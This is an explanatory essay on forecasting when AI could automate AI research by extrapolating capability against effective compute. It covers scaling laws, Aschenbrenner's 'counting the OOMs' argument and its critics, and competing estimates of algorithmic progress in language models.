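# Forecasting automated AI research by extrapolating capability against effective compute

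## What is effective compute, and what does a straight-line forecast claim?

Effective compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI model, adjusted for the quality of the training methods. Better methods reach the same performance with less calculation, so using them counts as doing more calculation. Some forecasters plot the ability of past models against effective compute on a logarithmic scale, fit a straight line, and extend it to predict when AI will do the work of AI researchers. They call this automated research, though they differ on how much of the work it includes.

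### Training compute and orders of magnitude

A language model is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text in short pieces, called tokens, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. This work consists of additions and multiplications, each of which is called a FLOP (floating-point operation). Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

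There are two common ways to estimate the total. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses a rule of about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, with two to run the model forward and four to work out how to correct its parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The other way is to count hardware. One Nvidia H100, the benchmark chip in the research organisation Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, *GATE* (2025), performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at peak. Epoch AI estimates that large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of their chips' peak speed. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40% would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

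Numbers this large are easier to handle by their exponents. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, and a base-10 logarithm gives the number of OOMs in a factor. Log 100 is 2, log 1,000 is 3, and a factor of 3 is about half an OOM. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP is as long as the step from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, although the second adds ten times as many operations.

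### Scaling laws

A model's loss is its average prediction error, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the token that comes next. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as training compute, data or model size grows. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when they split the compute well between model size and data, the loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute.

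The exponent is small, so the loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%. A loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.67 with ten times the compute, to 2.38 with a hundred times and to 2.12 with a thousand times. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

This formula implies that the loss approaches zero as compute grows. That cannot happen, because text is never fully predictable, and Kaplan and colleagues accepted that the curve must flatten somewhere. Later scaling laws therefore add a floor, giving L = F + k × C^(−α), where F is the loss that no amount of compute removes and k and α are constants. The part above the floor is the reducible loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, takes logarithms to get log(L − F) = log k − α log C. The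 reducible loss is therefore a power law that plots as a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic.

The exponents for total loss and reducible loss are easy to confuse. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a paper on training methods whose appendix surveys published scaling laws, reports that nearly all studies find an exponent of about 0.05 when they fit the total loss without a floor. For the reducible loss, it gives about 0.154, from the 2022 Chinchilla study. At these exponents, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the total loss and about 30% of the reducible loss.

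Nobody observes the floor directly, and the fitted exponent depends on the assumed floor. In the same paper's experiments, which span about four orders of magnitude of compute, one set of training runs gives an exponent of 0.048 with a very low floor and 0.074 with a high one. A curve with two exponents, about 0.21 at small scales and 0.03 at large scales, fits those runs better than any single power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* advises treating a scaling law as a local empirical model. That advice seems right, and it matters when extending a scaling law by several orders of magnitude.

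### Algorithmic efficiency and the compute-equivalent gain

Models improve through better algorithms as well as more compute. A better network design, or a better rule for adjusting the parameters, can reach the same performance with fewer FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance.

Fixing the level makes this measurable. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) set the level at the accuracy that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, reached on a standard image-recognition test. They trained later designs until each matched that accuracy and counted the operations used. The best design from 2019 needed one forty-fourth of AlexNet's compute.

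This figure excludes the effect of cheaper chips, which appear on the effective-compute axis as more physical compute because the developer can afford more FLOP. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) treats the falling price of compute and rising algorithmic efficiency as separate causes of falling training costs.

The compute-equivalent gain extends the comparison to almost any improvement. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match what the improvement achieves without extra compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it as follows:

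1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance, p.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model with the same compute C and the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and a new technique performs as well as an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the technique gives a fivefold gain in effective compute. This calculation assumes that developers train every model as efficiently as its methods allow. If the ordinary model were trained inefficiently, the calculation would overstate the technique's gain.

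The uncertainty comes from step 3, because often nobody has trained the larger model. Davidson and colleagues worked solely from published results, which in many cases gave only a lower bound. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute. For example, teaching a model to use a calculator helps with arithmetic, while more training tends to help with most things. Neither the gain nor effective compute shows that difference, because each is a single number.

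### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a stated reference date:

E = C × A

Here C is training compute in FLOP and A is the efficiency multiple, which equals 1 at the reference date. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log E = log C + log A

This sum lets us plot hardware and ideas on the same axis. A tenfold gain from either adds exactly 1 to log E, as a few made-up training runs show.

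| Training run | C (FLOP) | A | E | log E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10²⁵ | 1 | 10²⁵ | 25 |
| Ten times the compute | 10²⁶ | 1 | 10²⁶ | 26 |
| A ten times better algorithm | 10²⁵ | 10 | 10²⁶ | 26 |
| Both | 10²⁶ | 10 | 10²⁷ | 27 |

Hernandez and Brown made an early calculation of this kind with real figures. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold, and efficiency on their image-recognition measure rose 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase, or about 6.9 orders of magnitude, with about 5.5 from compute and 1.4 from algorithms. They explained the figure by comparing it to scaling up the models of 2012 with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Nobody ever trained such a model, and the 25-fold gain was measured on image recognition, while the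 largest runs included game-playing systems. Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

The formula also assumes that A is the same for small and large training runs. *GATE*, which expresses A as effective FLOP per FLOP, lists this among its limitations, because reducing algorithmic progress to one dimension misses improvements whose value varies with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single multiple with a function f(C), defined so that the new algorithm using compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old one using C. If f changes much with C, no single value of A is correct for all models on the graph.

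Effective compute needs a stated reference date because a FLOP spent with 2020 algorithms achieves less than a FLOP spent with 2026 algorithms. Suppose, for illustration, that the 2026 algorithms are 100 times as efficient. A training run of 10²⁶ physical FLOP in 2026 then counts as 10²⁸ in 2020 terms. Someone who compares the raw 10²⁶ with a target of 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 terms will think that four orders of magnitude remain, when only two do. As long as A is a single number, any reference date works if it is used consistently, because changing the date shifts log E by the same amount for every model and so doesn't change the distances between them.

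In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) multiply a model's parameters N and its training data D each by a factor that grows exponentially with the years since a reference year Y₀. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so together the two factors multiply compute by A = exp(g(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year of the model and g is the combined rate of algorithmic progress. A equals 1 in the year Y₀.

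Effective compute needs a measure of performance as well as a reference date, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, points out. Its example is "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss". The choice of baseline algorithm can matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues show that when algorithmic improvements depend on scale, the same history can look like exponential progress against one baseline and no progress against another.

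### The forecast as an equation

With the axis in place, the forecast is short:

capability = a + b log E

Capability may be a benchmark score, the length of task a model can finish, or a less precisely defined measure. The constant a sets the height of the line and adjusts for the choice of reference date. The slope b is the capability gained per order of magnitude of effective compute.

To predict a date, a forecaster needs the growth of C, the growth of A, the slope b, and the point on the line that counts as automated research. Physical compute is the easiest to follow, since it depends on chips, money and electricity. The forecaster has to infer the growth of A from comparisons like those above. The slope comes from past models and depends on how capability is measured. Choosing the point on the line is called calibration. The forecaster cannot get this point from past models, because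 none has yet done all the work of AI researchers.

Let D be the effective compute gap, the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute between present systems and automated research. On a straight line, D is the capability still missing divided by b. If C and A grow by g_C and g_A orders of magnitude a year, then

years remaining = D / (g_C + g_A)

When effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, each order of magnitude added to D makes the forecast date a year later. A forecaster who can estimate D directly does not need the slope b, but calculating D from measured performance requires both b and the target, and an error in either causes an error in D.

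Scaling laws do not by themselves justify the equation. They give a straight line for the logarithm of the reducible loss, whereas the forecast plots capability itself. In the example above, successive tenfold increases in compute lowered the loss by 0.33, then 0.29, then 0.26, so the loss itself follows a gentle curve. Prediction error also differs from the ability to do research. The empirical claim that capability rises in a straight line with log E therefore needs its own evidence.

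### Where the idea came from

Forecasts of this kind grew out of older attempts to predict human-level AI from the computing power of the brain, a history that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, and converted expected algorithmic progress into the same unit. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model added a feedback loop in which AI that automates part of AI research speeds up algorithmic progress. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner's *From GPT-4 to AGI* brought the argument to a wide audience in its simplest form, "believing in straight lines on a graph". Since 2025 some forecasts, including the AI Futures model, have estimated how far AI has to go by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, instead of comparing them with the brain.

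## How did "counting the OOMs" reach AI researchers by 2027?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He bases this on "counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude, of effective compute. He adds up the OOMs gained between OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023) and estimates how many more will follow by the end of 2027. He then asks what a second increase of about the same size would bring.

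### Counting compute and algorithms

Aschenbrenner takes his compute figures from Epoch AI, which estimates that OpenAI used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2, about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 in 2020, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. GPT-3 took 75 times as much compute as GPT-2, or 1.9 OOMs more. GPT-4 took between 27 and 133 times as much as GPT-3, or 1.4 to 2.1 OOMs more. He puts the total increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. The lowest estimate for GPT-4 gives 2,000 times, or 3.3 OOMs, but that difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

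The algorithmic part is harder to estimate because the leading companies had stopped publishing their efficiency gains. Aschenbrenner assumes a long-run trend of about half an OOM a year, which would give 2 OOMs over four years. But GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2, and OpenAI says it finished the main training of GPT-4 in 2022, so perhaps only two years of algorithmic progress separate GPT-2 from GPT-4. That would give 1 OOM, which he treats as a conservative lower bound.

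Aschenbrenner also makes a rough check using prices. At launch, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens, and GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. The cost of running a model depends mostly on its number of parameters. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, developers should add half an OOM of parameters for each OOM of effective compute, so GPT-4, which was far more capable, should have cost far more to run than GPT-3. Since the price hardly changed, he infers that algorithms supplied about half of the increase in effective compute between the two models. Physical compute supplied 1.4 to 2.1 OOMs, so algorithms would have supplied about the same amount, which is in the upper half of his range. The calculation is naive, as he says, because a company can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

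He thinks physical compute will very likely grow by 2 more OOMs in the years after GPT-4, which would take a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He thinks 3 OOMs are plausible, at a cost of more than $100 billion. He extends the trend in algorithmic progress for four years to get another 2 OOMs, with a range of 1 to 3. Easy improvements may run out, but someone could find another breakthrough like the Transformer, the network design behind these models, which he estimates gave roughly a tenfold gain.

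| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | From base model to chatbot; no number | From chatbot to agent; no number |

Five OOMs is a factor of 100,000. If OpenAI needed three months to train GPT-4, a company with 100,000 times the effective compute could train an equally good model in little more than a minute.

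Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 OOMs is slightly higher than his separate estimates for physical compute and algorithms suggest. His best guess for algorithms is 2 OOMs, so a total of 5 requires 3 OOMs of physical compute, which he calls only plausible. With the 2 OOMs of physical compute he considers very likely, the total is 4. Half an OOM a year from each source for four years also gives 4. Part of the difference may be that the end of 2027 is nearly five years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

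### From compute to an AI researcher

These sums concern inputs. To get from them to an AI researcher, Aschenbrenner needs an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Equal numbers of OOMs of effective compute bring equal jumps in ability.
2. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, about 5 OOMs took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler.
3. Developers will add about 5 more OOMs by the end of 2027.
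4. One more jump of the same size leads from a smart high-schooler to an AI researcher.

The school levels are mostly impressions of what each model could do. Aschenbrenner recalls that GPT-2 could string together a few plausible sentences but had trouble counting to five. GPT-3, which he compares to an elementary schooler, could correct grammar and do very basic arithmetic. GPT-4 could write complicated code and scored better than most high-school students on the SAT and Advanced Placement exams. He finds this comparison informative, though he calls comparisons of AI with human intelligence "difficult and flawed".

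Aschenbrenner had no data on the step from high-schooler to researcher because no model had made it. He set the effective compute gap D at about 5 by assuming that this step is as long as the one from preschooler to high-schooler. He also remarks that AI is developing about three times as fast as a child. If the preschooler is 5 and the high-schooler 17, AI covered twelve years of childhood in four years, and another twelve would make it 29, a reasonable age for a new researcher. This calculation uses only ages, so it doesn't show whether people gain as much ability between 17 and 29 as between 5 and 17, or whether a machine needs as much effective compute for the second step as for the first.

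Ability is hard to measure on one scale even in children. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, reports that when psychologists join tests for different school ages into a single scale, children's progress through school seems to speed up or slow down depending on the method, and little evidence favours either result. If we can't say how much a child improves between two school years, we can't use school years to measure how much a model has improved.

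The essay makes the same point about AI. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Measured in minutes, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 30 times the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. On a logarithmic scale, most of that difference disappears. Whether two jumps are equal therefore depends on the scale, and Aschenbrenner does not specify one in his argument.

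His own figures also don't give a fixed number of OOMs per school stage. Going from preschool to elementary school took about 2 OOMs, nearly all of them physical compute. Going from elementary school to the end of high school took 1.4 to 2.1 OOMs of physical compute and most of the 1 to 2 OOMs of algorithmic progress, or about 2.5 to 4 in total. Later stages may take more OOMs, or the labels may be too vague for this arithmetic, but either way the figures don't show that the next stage takes 5.

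If an AI researcher required 10 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4, the date would move from early 2028 to 2033, even if compute and algorithms together still added one OOM a year. A smaller requirement would make the date earlier. Growth could also fall short, and the low end of Aschenbrenner's range, 3 OOMs, is only half to two-thirds of the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

He gives the same date for three different targets: models that are as smart as experts and work as our coworkers, a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and systems that could automate almost all jobs done at a computer. A useful coworker could arrive well before a system that replaces the whole research staff.

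In 2025, *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried a unit with more data behind it, the standard deviation of human ability. Someone one standard deviation above average does better than about 84% of people. The essay converts the exam percentiles of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into this unit. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 on the SAT, 1.2 on the law-school admission test, and 1.0 and 1.4 on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE, a test for graduate school. It had perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, which suggests a gain of about one standard deviation per OOM "with big error bars".

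At that rate, 5 OOMs would add about five standard deviations. In a profession of two million people, that is roughly the distance from the median member to the best, so Aschenbrenner's second jump looks large enough. But the gains differ almost threefold between these exams, and doing well on exams isn't the same as doing research. The calculation also doesn't show where GPT-4 ranks among AI researchers, so we can't say where a gain of five standard deviations would put it.

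### Unhobbling

Aschenbrenner blames most of GPT-4's weaknesses on the way developers used it. They asked it for an answer without letting it work through the problem first, like asking a person to solve a hard maths problem with the first thing that came to mind. He calls removing such limits "unhobbling". It includes training on human ratings, prompting a model to reason step by step, and giving it tools or more information.

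These gains are not on his graph, which shows only base models, the models produced by the main training run. He says the gains are hard to put on the same scale, but guesses they are roughly as large as those from compute and from algorithmic efficiency.

The conclusion nevertheless depends on gains from unhobbling. If unhobbling falls short, he writes, we may be stuck with "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". To become a researcher, a model would have to absorb a project's background as a new employee does, use a computer as a person does, and work on a problem for weeks.

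Aschenbrenner does estimate the size of this last change. He thinks GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens of connected reasoning, or a few minutes of thought at a human pace of about 100 tokens a minute. Millions of tokens would correspond to months, an increase of about 4 OOMs. A 2021 study of the board game Hex found that 1.2 OOMs more compute during play could replace 1 OOM of training compute. If language models behaved similarly, 4 OOMs more thinking would be worth about 3 OOMs more training compute. He presents this only as a possibility and compares the gain to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That gain would be more than half of the total he expects on the plotted line, but the estimate relies on a result from a board game, which has a fixed goal and a clear winner.

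He also writes that a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a company like a new employee, may not need a base model much better than GPT-4. If so, the worker does not need the 5 OOMs, and its arrival date depends mainly on when developers solve the problems that the graph leaves out. Even if it does need them, it also needs the unhobbling. Either way, the plotted line alone is not enough to predict when automated research will arrive.

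### Criticisms and replies

The day after Aschenbrenner published, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacked the graph in *AGI by 2027?* (Marcus, 2024). He objects that putting effective compute on one vertical axis and school levels on the other "presupposes its own conclusion", and he calls every data point imaginary. This is fair about the school levels but too harsh on compute, for which Epoch AI has real, though uncertain, estimates. The school levels don't tell us where to put an AI researcher, even if, as Aschenbrenner could reply, he offers them as a rough, qualitative guide to past progress.

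Marcus also denies that GPT-4 was on the level of a smart high-schooler. He says it did some things better and some worse, and very few reliably. He wouldn't hire it as a lifeguard or a grocery worker even if it had a robot body. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, calls the comparison a leap of faith that serves as the baseline for the rest of the argument. He notes that a typical high-schooler can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but that you can trust one not to invent cases for a legal brief.

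Aschenbrenner can fairly answer the objection about physical jobs, since he is forecasting AI research and accepts that robotics may take longer. Unreliability is harder for him to answer, because an AI researcher that fabricates results is not much use. Marcus's remark that bright high-school students do original work also matters here, because research requires originality. If GPT-4 knew far more than a high-schooler but was far less reliable and original, its average level matters less than how far it fell short of a researcher in reliability and originality. That gap could be much larger than the comparison to school levels suggests.

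A related objection is that comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler counts only what the preschooler can do today and leaves out her ability to learn, which a researcher also needs. She can become an AI researcher by learning for twenty-odd years, while GPT-2 kept the same parameters until OpenAI trained a successor. Aschenbrenner can partly reply that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from reference materials in its prompt. But he concedes that models had no good way to turn what they learned from a prompt into a lasting skill, and he lists long-term memory among the things they lacked.

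The idea of hobbling also makes the high-schooler label hard to test. Whenever GPT-4 failed at something a smart high-schooler could do, Aschenbrenner could say that it had the ability but developers had not yet unlocked it. Sometimes this was true. On METR's agent tasks, which require a model to act over many steps, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%. It scored 20% with the further training it had at release, and nearly 40% with later training, tools and supporting software. However, these tests revealed the hidden ability only after someone had unlocked it, so we can't use them to identify which of the remaining failures are also due to hobbling.

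Kannegieter doubted that unhobbling could make models reason at all. Part of his evidence was ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. That evidence was out of date by December 2024, when OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 87.5% in a high-compute setting. On this point Aschenbrenner's optimism held up better than the criticism. But Kannegieter also observed that Aschenbrenner argues for unhobbling largely by describing what could happen or seems possible, and a high score on puzzles doesn't show when those things would happen.

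Another complaint is that the meaning of an OOM shifts. In the chapter, it can be a tenfold increase in training compute, algorithmic efficiency, or tokens of reasoning, or a tenfold fall in the cost of running a model. At times the count of OOMs seems to stand for intelligence itself. The best reply is that Aschenbrenner says early on that he will measure each improvement in units of effective compute. This definition is enough for physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, because the compute-equivalent gain gives the unit a definite meaning. It works less well for unhobbling, since he admits that the conversion is hard, and it fails for ability, because nobody has a way to convert school years into FLOP.

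Aschenbrenner says "the error bars are large". His main worry is a shortage of training data. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large public copy of the internet held only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Repeating the same text helps for a while, but the benefit is almost gone after about 16 repetitions. Developers could then keep adding effective compute while their models barely improved, and equal OOMs would no longer bring equal jumps. He sees "a very real chance things stall out", though he expects the companies to find a solution. Kannegieter complains that the headlines are much firmer than these caveats. The chapter does state that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", which is a stronger claim than "strikingly plausible".

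Later reassessments have mostly checked the inputs. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which its author drafted with help from Anthropic's model Claude, grades the growth of effective compute as on track and the arrival of AI researchers by 2027 as open. The first grade relies on a 2025 audit by Nathan Delisle, who found the predicted pace roughly supported, with individual models up to half an OOM above or below the trend. This is a real success for the forecast, but a forecaster could predict the growth of effective compute exactly and still be several OOMs wrong about how much is needed to reach AI researchers.

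Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026), for which Claude checked the essay's claims, comes closer to addressing whether the jumps were equal. According to the scorecard, Harris found that models had met the benchmark predictions but that the leap had felt less dramatic than Aschenbrenner described. This counts slightly against Aschenbrenner, though an impression of a leap's size is no better a measurement than a school level. The scorecard's author plans to mark the 2027 prediction wrong if no system has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by the start of 2028, and is still asking readers how to define "meaningful".

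## How is algorithmic progress turned into a multiple of compute?

Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms increase effective compute by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3. Other researchers have estimated yearly factors of 6, 16 and 60. The estimates differ partly because the data is poor and partly because they measure different things.

Researchers have tried to estimate the efficiency multiple A from the prediction errors of past language models, from benchmark scores, from the compute later models needed to match earlier ones, and from the prices companies charge.

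### Fitting a scaling law with a time trend

The best-known estimate comes from the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They start from a scaling law that treats model size and training data separately:

L = F + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, F is the floor, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The N term is the error due to the model's finite size, and the D term is the error due to the finite amount of data. Multiplying N and D by the yearly growth factors described earlier gives a newer model the same predicted loss as an older one with more parameters and more data.

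"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" collects more than 400 language models that researchers had tested on Wikipedia text or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. For 231 of these, it has the loss, the date, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. It uses at most three models from any one publication, so that near-copies don't count as independent evidence. It then compares about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time, fitting each version to the rest, and checking how well it predicts the omitted model's loss.

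The fit gives separate growth rates for the efficiency of parameters and of data. Because training compute is roughly 6ND, the two rates can be added. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8. The estimated doubling time is 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3 times. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later Epoch AI review by the paper's lead author, gives a wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year after an update of the data.

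Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that algorithms improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold, or 10.3 orders of magnitude. Physical compute contributed 6 of these.

Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. They observed no gain of 22,000 times, or even 10,000, in their data, because nobody in 2014 trained a huge model that a small modern one could match. The total therefore depends on the fitted rate being right. They also estimated the gain from the Transformer alone at 7.2 times, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. This is close to Aschenbrenner's guess of tenfold and equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

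The main weakness of the method is that newer models have usually also been larger, so it is hard to tell from historical data how much algorithmic progress and model size each contributed to better performance.

### Bias from the choices of AI developers

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the fitted equation assumes all developers have the same algorithms in a given year. But some have better algorithms than others, and developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in small experiments. Algorithm quality may therefore be correlated with the size of the training run.

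This could bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, perhaps because they have the best engineers for both. Some of the benefit of their algorithms will then look like a benefit of data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low. But a developer with much better algorithms may be able to beat its competitors with a modest amount of data and have no reason to use more. In that case the estimate will be too high.

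Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper, setting the true rate of progress in data efficiency at 45% a year. The method gave 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, so Whitfill advises against taking them too seriously.

To find out which case applies, Whitfill compares two estimates of the exponent β, which measures how quickly the loss falls as data increases. Experiments that keep the algorithms fixed give about 0.37, while the historical data gives about 0.04. The exponent is used to convert a lower loss into an equivalent increase in data. If we ignore the floor, a 10% lower loss is equivalent to 1.3 times the data at an exponent of 0.37 and 14 times the data at 0.04. On this comparison, the historical method overstates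 the growth rate about ninefold. If that applied to the whole yearly gain, a gain of 3 times a year would become 1.13 times.

Whitfill presents the ninefold figure only as a first estimate, and there is good reason to doubt it. The experiments used a scaling law with a floor, whereas the historical fit generally omits the floor because the data is too noisy to locate it. This omission lowers the exponent even when there is no selection bias. But it should also lower the estimated effect of time by about the same proportion, so the rate of progress, which is the ratio of the two, should change little. The 2024 paper supports this, since adding a floor barely changed its doubling times. Whitfill's argument shows that the true uncertainty is larger than the published interval, but not that progress was nine times slower.

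### Fitting benchmark scores to compute

Benchmarks test more useful skills than predicting text, but most last only a year or two before the best models answer nearly everything correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that the score is an S-shaped function of the difference between them. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Researchers can then compare a model that took only easy tests with one that took only hard tests, as long as overlapping results from other models link the two sets.

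They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models. The units are arbitrary, but GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65 in its high-effort setting. The next equation relates capability to training compute C:

capability = k ln C + q

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is the capability gained as compute grows, and q is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. We can rewrite the right-hand side as k ln(C × e^(q/k)). The quantity in brackets is effective compute, and e^(q/k) is the efficiency multiple A. The yearly gain follows in four steps:

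1. Find a family of models that a developer trained with the same algorithms and data but different amounts of compute, and take k from the slope of its line.
2. Use k to calculate q for every other model with a known capability and training compute.
3. Measure how much q rises each year among the most capable models.
4. Divide that rise by k and raise e to the result.

Only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and q rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times, though each family alone gives a different figure.

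| Family that supplies k | k | Yearly rise in q | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) |

The full range is therefore a factor of 1 to 50 per year. A small k, which means that compute adds little capability, raises the estimate in two ways. Better algorithms must account for more of the improvement, and matching their contribution would take more compute. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it, so the central estimate depends heavily on twelve models from one company.

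They also estimated the rate in other ways. Taking k from all models with known training compute gives only 2.7 times a year. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the slope includes some algorithmic progress and k comes out too high. A single regression on compute and date gives 20 times a year, but the effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate there too. Following the models with the highest q, instead of the most capable ones, gives 9 times a year. These estimates all imply fast progress, but they differ too much to settle on a rate.

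All of them also assume a fixed k. Better algorithms then move the whole line up without changing its slope, so they are worth the same multiple of compute at 10²¹ FLOP as at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues say they did not have enough data to test this assumption in detail. The assumption may well be wrong, since Gundlach and colleagues found in their training experiments that the largest gains grew with scale.

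### Tracking how much compute later models need

A more direct method is to measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls, as Hernandez and Brown did for AlexNet's performance. The result depends on the level chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter less. If the target is hard, early models might need an enormous amount of compute, and almost all of the progress seems to come from algorithms.

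*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore uses many levels of performance. It measures performance with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and takes training compute from Epoch AI's database. For each level of the index, Scher finds the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models shows how fast the required compute fell.

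Twelve capability levels between 5 and 60 had enough models to fit a line, with data from March 2023 to September 2025. The median slope is 1.21 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, or a factor of 16. Scher's weighted average, which gives more weight to levels with more evidence, is 1.76 OOMs a year, or a factor of 57, rounded to 60 in the title.

The individual slopes range from 2 times to 30,000 times a year. The largest is for level 45 and covers only about seven months of 2025. Without that level, Scher's weighted average would fall from 57 to about 25 times a year, while the median would hardly change. The median therefore seems the better summary of this data.

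Measuring algorithmic progress over short periods can produce absurd rates. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Over a year, that pace would multiply efficiency by 5¹², or about 244 million. The gap arose because xAI had used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI, not because anyone had discovered a fivefold improvement in that month.

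In the comments on Scher's full post, one critic argued that the estimate was high because of two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44 times and the same median as before, 16 times. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought the method unreliable, because its results varied so widely and depended on choices that should not matter much.

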